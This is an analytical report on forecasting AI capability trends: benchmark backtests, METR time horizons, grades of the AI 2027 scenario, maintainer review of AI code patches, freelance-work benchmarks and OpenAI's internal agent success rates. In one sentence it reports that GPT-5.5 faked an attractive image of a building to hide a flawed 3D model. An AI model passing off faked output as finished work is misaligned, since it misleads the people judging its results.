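Forecasters who extended benchmark trends in 2025 were nearly always right that scores would rise, but much less reliable about how fast. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than many of them expected, while METR's time horizon and scores on cybersecurity tasks rose faster.

### Testing a method on the past

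Researchers can backtest a trend by hiding the scores of every model released after a cutoff date, predicting those scores, and comparing the errors with those of a simple baseline, such as assuming that the best score will never change. A method that can't beat that baseline isn't useful for forecasting.

For example, Lee gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. A forecaster at the end of 2023 could have fitted various curves to those two scores and predicted the next two years.

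| Method | Forecast for 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.4% | 86.4% | 3 |
| Straight line | 100.6% | 114.7% | 18 |
| S-curve levelling off at 100% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 5 |
| S-curve levelling off at 93.5% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 2 |
| Actual score (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1) | 88.7% | 90.2% | |

The straight line fails because it predicts scores above 100%. The ordinary S-curve is much better but still less accurate than assuming no change. Only the last curve is more accurate than that baseline, and it levels off at 93.5% because about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. If the forecaster learned about those errors from the later scores, she used data she was supposed to have hidden, and the backtest doesn't show that the curve can predict later results.

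A backtest that fits a trend to two scores and uses a single cutoff date has too little data to show how well extrapolation works. A better backtest uses more scores and repeats the forecast from several cutoff dates under the same rules, using only scores that were public at each date.

### Six methods for predicting agents' scores

In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and three colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which compared six forecasting methods. The one-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability from compute or release date, then predict the score from that measure.

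The study used two general measures, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results across several benchmarks. Elo is a rating system from chess. People compare answers from two models, and the model whose answer they prefer gains points from the other. Combining two starting points with three routes to a score (direct, through PC-1 or through Elo) gives six methods.

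Forecasting Elo ratings first and then converting them to benchmark scores is useful when a benchmark is new, because few models have scores on it but many have Elo ratings. Suppose the best Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, and each 100 points raises the log-odds of success on the benchmark by 1. If the best model scores 50% today, next year's best should score about 73%. Forecasters can estimate the yearly rise from the long record of Elo ratings, so they need the few benchmark results only to estimate how success changes with Elo.

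The drawback is that either relationship can change. If a company trains its model to use programming tools, the model may score higher on coding tasks without writing answers that people prefer in a chat. A forecast of its coding score based on its Elo rating would then be too low.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that general-purpose agents would score 55% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026 with little effort to improve their performance, and 85% with a lot of effort. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%. This score should be compared with the higher forecast, which was about four points too high. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 71.7% when they made the forecast, so a forecast of no change would have been about nine points too low.

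The forecast beat the baseline, but its two versions were 30 points apart, so almost any score from 50% to 90% would have been close to one of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also notes a significant upgrade to Epoch's testing harness in February 2026. A model's score that winter could therefore have been closer to one forecast or the other depending on the month it was tested.

### What 421 forecasters expected

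AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, so the respondents were not a cross-section of experts. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

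| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |
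| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. This is a good result for one-year forecasts, particularly as scores on three of the benchmarks rose by more than 15 points.

The Cybench forecast was the worst. Epoch AI guesses from the written explanations that some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend and just thought the tasks sounded hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny.

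SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Some forecasters expected scores to stay on the steep part of the S-curve until they reached nearly 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since other analyses suggested that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI's later audit found that at least 16% had tests that reject correct solutions. If that is right, a model that solved every problem legitimately might have scored only about 84%, and the forecasters' main mistake was overestimating the highest achievable score.

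The close match on RE-Bench is partly luck. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches human experts. The 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. For OSWorld, Epoch AI's analysis at first gave the year's best score as 66.3%. Correcting that to 72.6% doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

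People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so one year of forecasts did little to show which group was right about the longer term. Two people can also expect the same benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters.

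The same forecasters did worse on questions beyond benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. They also underestimated growth. Their forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, but revenue multiplied by about 4.8.

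They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. A single event can't show that 30% was the wrong probability, but Epoch AI also cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate prediction records) greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

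### METR's trend a year later

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suspected faster growth in time horizons. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that faster growth at one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a little over 11 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending the different trends from the earlier model's horizon of about one hour gives these predictions for the later one:

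| Doubling time | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 3 hours |
| 5 months | 4.7 hours |
| 4 months | 7 hours |
| 3 months | 14 hours |

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, models would not have reached 12 hours until about April 2027, 14 months later than they did.

The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between the faster trends. Its 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours excludes the seven-month prediction but includes 7 and 14 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours.

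The tasks also changed between the forecast and the result. On the January 2026 tasks, Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dividing by the ratio of 1.2 that Costa found between the two sets gives about 3 doublings on the original tasks, or a horizon of about 8 hours. With Costa's margin of error, the range is 6 to 11.5 hours. The change of tasks therefore probably explains less than a third of the forecast's error, measured in doublings.

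People who knew about the faster trend also guessed too low. In an informal Twitter poll shortly before METR published its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, the average guess was 7.9 hours. A mid-January forecast of time horizons for 2026 already seemed clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

The error may have grown since then. In April 2026, Lee assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected models to handle week-long tasks (40 hours of human work) in 2027. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can already do so. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours, the seven-month trend would have predicted only 6 hours, and a four-month trend 23 hours. This comparison is only a rough check, because the 40-hour figure comes second-hand from a news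 site and METR had added longer tasks again by then.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also underestimated growth. It first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend. The first rate implies that task length grows 2.8-fold in a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold.

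These two cases are not fully independent. Both organisations test models from the same few companies on verifiable computer tasks, so a single advance in training could have made both forecasts too low.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Unlike most stories about the future, it gives enough numbers with specific dates that readers can check its predictions.

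AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, the quantities that the scenario predicted for 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That is a miss of 10.5 points, about four times the error of a forecast of no change. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October, a level the scenario predicted companies would reach in June.

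The overall figure is 65% if each category of prediction gets equal weight, and 75% if each of the 15 individual predictions does. The second figure is higher because seven of the predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project prefers to weight the categories equally because its main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of compute will produce. That is a sensible reason for anyone interested in what the models can do.

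METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The first comparison is better for judging the model, but readers saw the faulty curve, so the second is better for judging what they were told to expect. Naam finds a wider gap between AI 2027's curve and real tasks inside OpenAI.

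Earlier assessments of the scenario by other people disagreed about how to describe the same delay. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged in the autumn that progress was roughly one month behind the scenario. *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025* (2025) replied that the August predictions had been made only four months in advance, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20 to 25% slower than predicted.

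Both descriptions can be correct, because one gives the error in timing and the other the error in rate. If progress stays 20% slower than predicted, a milestone predicted for four months ahead arrives one month late, and one predicted for two years ahead arrives six months late. If a single late release caused the delay, every later milestone will also be one month late. Results from the first few months are not enough to tell which case applies.

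According to the reply, the missing scores would arrive in October or November. That was still too early for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score at the end of the year was below the 85% predicted for mid-2025. The AI 2027 scenario correctly predicted that scores on this benchmark would rise, but they rose more slowly than predicted. METR's seven-month trend also had the direction right, but its rate was too low.

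The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at roughly 70 to 90% of AI 2027's pace. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the group left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it also removes the SWE-bench prediction, one of the scenario's clearest failures.

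Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software, also received a low grade. The scenario predicted an uplift of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The group now believes it overestimated the uplift in early 2025, so the scenario started too high. A measure of pace describes this error poorly, because progress from the true starting point might have been as fast as predicted.

METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and its findings appeared in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

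Zvi (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets this as being several months ahead of AI 2027. The range is too wide to support that conclusion, since 1.3 would put progress well behind the scenario and 3 would put it well ahead. The two figures also measure different things, because a model's abilities depend on both compute and software research. METR warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. It also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

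AI 2027 describes a scenario that its authors had said was faster than their median expectation, so grades showing slower progress than the scenario do not by themselves show that their forecasts were wrong.

### Choices that can distort a backtest

A forecaster who already knows the results can make almost any method look good by choosing where the data start. Starting METR's trend in 2024 gives a better prediction for Opus 4.6 than starting it in 2019. But in early 2025, Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the shorter trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. To prefer it then, they would have needed a reason that didn't depend on later results.

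Extrapolating from only the most recent trend can also mislead. GPT-4's horizon barely grew between March and November 2023. Extending that trend for two years would have given a horizon of about 4 minutes in November 2025, while extending the seven-month doubling time would have given 39 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. Both predictions were far too low, but the one based on the seven-month doubling time was much closer.

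Keeping only record-setting models also introduces error. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR mainly adds models it expects to set records. Some models set records partly because their measurements were too high. Suppose several equally good models have independent errors with a standard deviation of one doubling. On average, the best of two results will be about 0.6 doublings too high, and the best of ten about 1.5. If evaluators test more models each year, the record can therefore rise even when the models do not improve.

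This effect is probably smaller for METR's horizons, because models that attempt the same tasks share much of their error. The same post goes too far in arguing that METR's S-shaped formula almost guarantees a steady exponential trend. The formula contains no dates, so the trend would be flat if new models stopped solving more tasks.

A backtest must also fit and score a trend on the same kind of models. A trend fitted to all models will look too low when scored against the record-holders. The difference is large on Epoch AI's index, where frontier scores have risen more than twice as fast as those of other models.

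Including many saturated tests in a backtest makes forecasting seem easier than it is, because scores barely change near the ceiling and any method that predicts a score near it will look accurate. Leaving them out has the opposite effect, because the tests still in use are those on which models improved slowly. A backtest that used only those tests would omit FrontierMath Tier 4, which models saturated within 14 months.

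Replacement benchmarks often arrive too late for anyone to have forecast results on them. The AI Futures Project considers several newer benchmarks among the most important to watch in 2026, but AI 2027 contains no predictions for them because they did not exist when the group wrote it. Apart from the time horizon, the scenario therefore has no 2026 benchmark predictions for the group to grade.

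## Does passing a benchmark mean the work is good enough to use?

On many coding benchmarks, a model completes a task if its code passes a set of automatic tests. But in a software project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) reviews each proposed change, or patch, before accepting it. The maintainer may reject working code because it has no documentation or will be hard to modify later. In two METR studies, reviewers rejected at least half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

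### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the maintainers' tests, and its code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged none of them ready to accept, not even the four that had passed the tests.

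| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but weak evidence about the rest of the patch. Most of the flaws were small. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do a whole task. A rejected patch could therefore still save someone about 50 minutes, minus the time spent reading and understanding it. METR calls these estimates very rough, and its staff did not maintain the code themselves.

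Small flaws matter because a usable patch has to avoid all of them. If a model had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it would meet all five only 33% of the time. As with problems that need many correct steps, the share of usable patches can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

Four passing patches are too few to estimate what share of passing patches are acceptable. Even if half were, reviewers would reject all four one time in 16.

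In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

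The projects had already accepted all the human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a score of 50%.

On average, the models scored about 56% on the automatic tests and about 32% in the maintainers' reviews after the adjustment. METR summarises this by saying that roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing patches.

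The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written by the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches did not properly fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be noticeably worse than the Anthropic models' code.

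METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a flaw in all four of the passing patches from 2025. But the study was harsh in giving each model a single attempt, since a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and submits a better version. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Its figure of one half therefore describes unrevised work and isn't a limit on what the models can do.

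OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also reject correct solutions, partly because developers write them to check one specific change. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. Correcting for wrongly rejected patches barely changed METR's results.

### Whether the gap is closing

There is weak evidence that the gap between automatic test scores and the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate widened with newer models, and no good evidence that it narrowed. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the acceptance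 rate rose faster than the test scores.

The simplest explanation for the widening gap between test pass rates and maintainers' acceptance rates is that models passed more tests while the share of passing patches that were good enough stayed about the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 32% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 66%. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing patches from every model, the gap would have roughly doubled too, widening by about 12 percentage points a year. METR observed slightly less widening than that, so the wider gap doesn't mean that newer models write worse code.

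If the share of passing patches that maintainers accept stays at just over half, a model that passed every test would still produce acceptable work only just over half the time. To reach 80%, it would have to improve at things the tests don't measure. This is a more serious problem for forecasters than a time horizon that is too long by a constant factor, because correcting the horizon only moves the forecast date later.

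METR found that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. This compares only two models, and the study includes none released after September 2025, so the share for current models could be quite different.

### Paid work, judged by people

Software is unusual in having automatic tests. For most professional work, someone has to check the result. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed. The best agent completed six of them (2.5%) to a professional standard.

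Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* collected 550 projects from freelancers on the job site Upwork and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. It excluded work that needed physical labour or direct contact with the client. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files.

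The best result on this benchmark rose more than sixfold in under eight months. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of the projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The judges had scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but if it had failed all the others, its rate would still have been 14.6%. The best rate today is probably higher, since Anthropic has released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026) discusses alongside this benchmark in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

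If the rate follows an S-curve, a second rise of the same size would bring it to about 59% within another eight months. This forecast is based on two data points, and one model accounts for much of the rise, so it only roughly indicates how fast a low score could become a high one.

The index also directly tests whether time horizons carry over to other work. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours on software tasks is about the length of the median freelance project, but the model completed only 4.17% of the freelance projects. The freelancers' self-reported hours may be inaccurate, but no plausible error would explain the gap between 50% and 4.17%. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 1.25%, although its ECI of about 153 is close to GPT-5.2's.

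OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives a much more favourable picture. OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, then had others in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a human one without knowing which was which.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Projects that freelancers had completed | Tasks that professionals based on their own work |
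| Human time | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 | Mean of about 7 hours |
| Typical results | 3D models, architectural drawings, video, audio, web apps | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Counted as success | Judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the human's | Judges prefer the AI's work or call it a tie |
| First best result | 2.5% (October 2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) |
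| Later result | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |

Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's, so their standards are similar, but their tasks differ much more. A language model can produce a report or a spreadsheet almost entirely by writing text and code. To design a ring or a bathroom, it has to operate specialised software and see whether the result looks right. METR found far shorter time horizons for visual computer use than for software tasks. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the building while its 3D model was still flawed.

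Task length probably explains some of the difference too, because the freelance projects take longer and AI succeeds less often on longer tasks. Neither percentage measures how much of the economy's work AI can do. GDPval is more relevant to accountants, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to architects.

Using AI models as judges would make such tests much cheaper, but The Decoder reports that on the freelance projects, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true success rate and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. The judge still ranked the models correctly, so an AI judge may be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for deciding whether either one's work is usable. The company Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge in its own version of GDPval, and METR suspects that scores on that version also overstate usefulness in real workflows.

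Partial credit can mislead in a similar way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards expected of human staff. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, satisfying an average of 65% of the marking scheme. But Epoch AI might still not publish a chart that meets two-thirds of the requirements. The score does show improvement, since AI failed every task in an earlier test in which Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job.

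### Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Benchmark designers tend to choose tidy tasks because a program has to score them, which Naam describes as a selection bias against the messiness of real work. METR has acknowledged the problem, and Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the form of the answer and reduces the need for sensible value judgments. None of the tasks involve working with or against other agents, and few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly.

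Kwa and colleagues measured how much this matters by counting how many of their 16 messiness features each task had. Models improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, but among tasks of similar length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature.

The average task scored about 3 for messiness, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. If success kept falling at the same rate as messiness rose, the extra six points would lower it by nearly 50 percentage points. None of the tasks was messy enough to test this.

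METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, moved closer to work of this kind by including tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

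Models have still improved at designing tests. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can clear METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use. The ratings have no numerical scale, so they can show progress but can't give a doubling time to compare with the one for software. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

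The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Does verifiability explain the difference?

Many researchers suspect that AI improves fastest, and is most useful, on tasks whose results are easy to check, because developers can use the checks in reinforcement learning and users can tell when to try again.

The most striking support comes from mathematics. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines, far more than any person could read. Because Lean checks the steps, mathematicians need only confirm that the theorem in the file is really the Riemann Hypothesis and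 that the proof relies on no improper assumptions.

Translating existing software into another programming language has a similar advantage, because the old version's tests describe most of what the new version must do. One example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust. Passing the old tests is good evidence that the new program behaves like the old one. But it isn't evidence that the new code will be easy to maintain, and poor code quality was one of the main reasons maintainers gave METR for rejecting patches.

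These successes suggest that benchmark gains sometimes carry over to real work. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is valuable regardless of how the same model scores on ring design.

However, a simple version of the verifiability hypothesis fits OpenAI's internal data poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working without help succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

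Results were better for communication than for code, even though code is easier to verify. A program can run code and measure its speed, but it can't easily tell whether a message to colleagues is clear. Verifiability is therefore at most one of several causes. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, and people may accept a wider range of messages than of programs.

The freelance projects raise a similar difficulty. Some of that work is fairly easy to verify, since anyone with the right software can check whether a floor plan has the correct dimensions. Models seem to fail at it partly because they are bad at using graphical programs.

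The evidence better fits a narrower hypothesis, that gains on a benchmark carry over to real work when the benchmark's check covers everything the user needs. Lean checks nearly everything that makes a proof correct. The tests in SWE-bench Verified check whether a patch works but not whether a maintainer would accept it, and many passing patches failed on that second requirement. Even the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis needed more work once users wanted a shorter one. Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, and a program could easily check that work too by counting the lines and rechecking the proof.

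The hypothesis also suggests a practical test, which is whether a manager would use any result that passed the automatic check, even if she hadn't looked at it herself. If she would, the trend in benchmark scores is a reasonable guide to what she will get. If not, she needs people to review a sample of the work and to repeat the review with newer models, because the share they accept may change.

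The gap between tests and human review might not be a lasting barrier if developers can build checks for the qualities that tests miss. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that AI judges could score subjective qualities well enough to train models on them. The judges' results on the freelance projects suggest it is too early to rely on this. If a judge accepts a faked picture of a building, a model trained on its scores could learn to produce better fakes.

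## How long are the tasks that AI agents complete inside AI companies?

In October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI completed without help almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. That suggests a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours on real work, while benchmark scores suggest one of more than a day. Much of the gap may be due to OpenAI's researchers working faster than the people METR timed. It is less clear whether the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly, because the answer depends on the success rate used.

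### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI has published two sets of results for the coding agents that its own researchers use. The first, released in September 2026, covers January to July. The second, from November, compares March with October. The tasks are ordinary requests from people in the research organisation, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. The data cover most, but not all, of their use of agents.

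The tasks came from real work rather than a test. OpenAI sorted them by an estimate of how long a human would take and used an AI agent to classify the results. For example, if a researcher asked for a fix to a training program that keeps crashing, the estimate might be three hours, and the classifier could then search the records for whether the program ran properly afterwards.

The September results leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias them in either direction. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%. Researchers may often abandon failing tasks without leaving a record, which would make the reported rate too high.

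OpenAI also dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. That minimum is fairly low, since a rate of 46% measured from 50 independent sessions would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, though most of the samples may be much larger.

In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November report's figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention, according to TechRadar. That makes them easier to compare with METR's tests, in which models get no help.

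An unaided success rate understates what agents and people can do together. If over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed help in October, an unaided rate of 35% would imply a total success rate of more than 70%. The unaided rate may also slightly understate what agents can do alone, since researchers sometimes interrupt an agent only because they have changed their minds.

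### Results by length and kind of work

OpenAI reported large improvements between March and October:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete at success rates of around 23 to 35% therefore more than doubled in seven months. This conclusion doesn't depend on fitting a curve, but it assumes that the tasks and grading stayed comparable.

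Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) supplements the figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with success rates for technical questions and for building environments.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
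| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Some of these categories are broad phases of research and others are specific jobs, so they may overlap. But the range is wide enough to show that how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty here. Someone monitoring a training run for four hours may spend most of that time waiting for something to go wrong, while four hours of programming involves many more chances to make a mistake.

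The table covers only work that researchers delegate. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in the September data. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied nearly all the central ideas behind its recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes one exception, in which pretraining researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

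The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports on delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours. The title leaves out "delegated", so the figure sounds like a share of everything researchers do. If researchers keep the hardest tasks for themselves, agents would complete a smaller share of all two-to-four-hour work.

### Estimating a time horizon from real requests

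METR's logistic formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons, though OpenAI has not published or endorsed these estimates. They assume that a typical task in each range falls at the range's geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 on the shorter tasks and −0.62 on the longer ones. Task length doubles between the two, so the slope β is 0.46, and:

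50% time horizon = 2.8 hours × 2^(−0.16/0.46) = 2.2 hours

The same calculation for March gives a slope of 0.69 and a horizon of 51 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months.

If the typical tasks were really 2.5 and 5 hours long, both horizons would be 12% shorter and the doubling time would stay the same. A more serious weakness is that a line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. The estimates are more trustworthy near the two measured ranges than far from them.

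On the same October line, agents working unaided would complete about 17% of three-day tasks (24 working hours). OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and requires no particular success rate, so the announcement is compatible with agents failing most three-day tasks when they work alone.

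### Naam's case that the benchmarks mislead

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to criticize benchmark forecasts more directly than any other source. He compares 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and estimates that OpenAI's agents have a horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks. This estimate is already generous, because he raised it above OpenAI's own figure to allow for unsolvable or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools.

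Naam's other example is a similar chart that Google released with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced the model as one for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. Naam puts the 80% horizon in Google's chart at about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it gives no growth rate.

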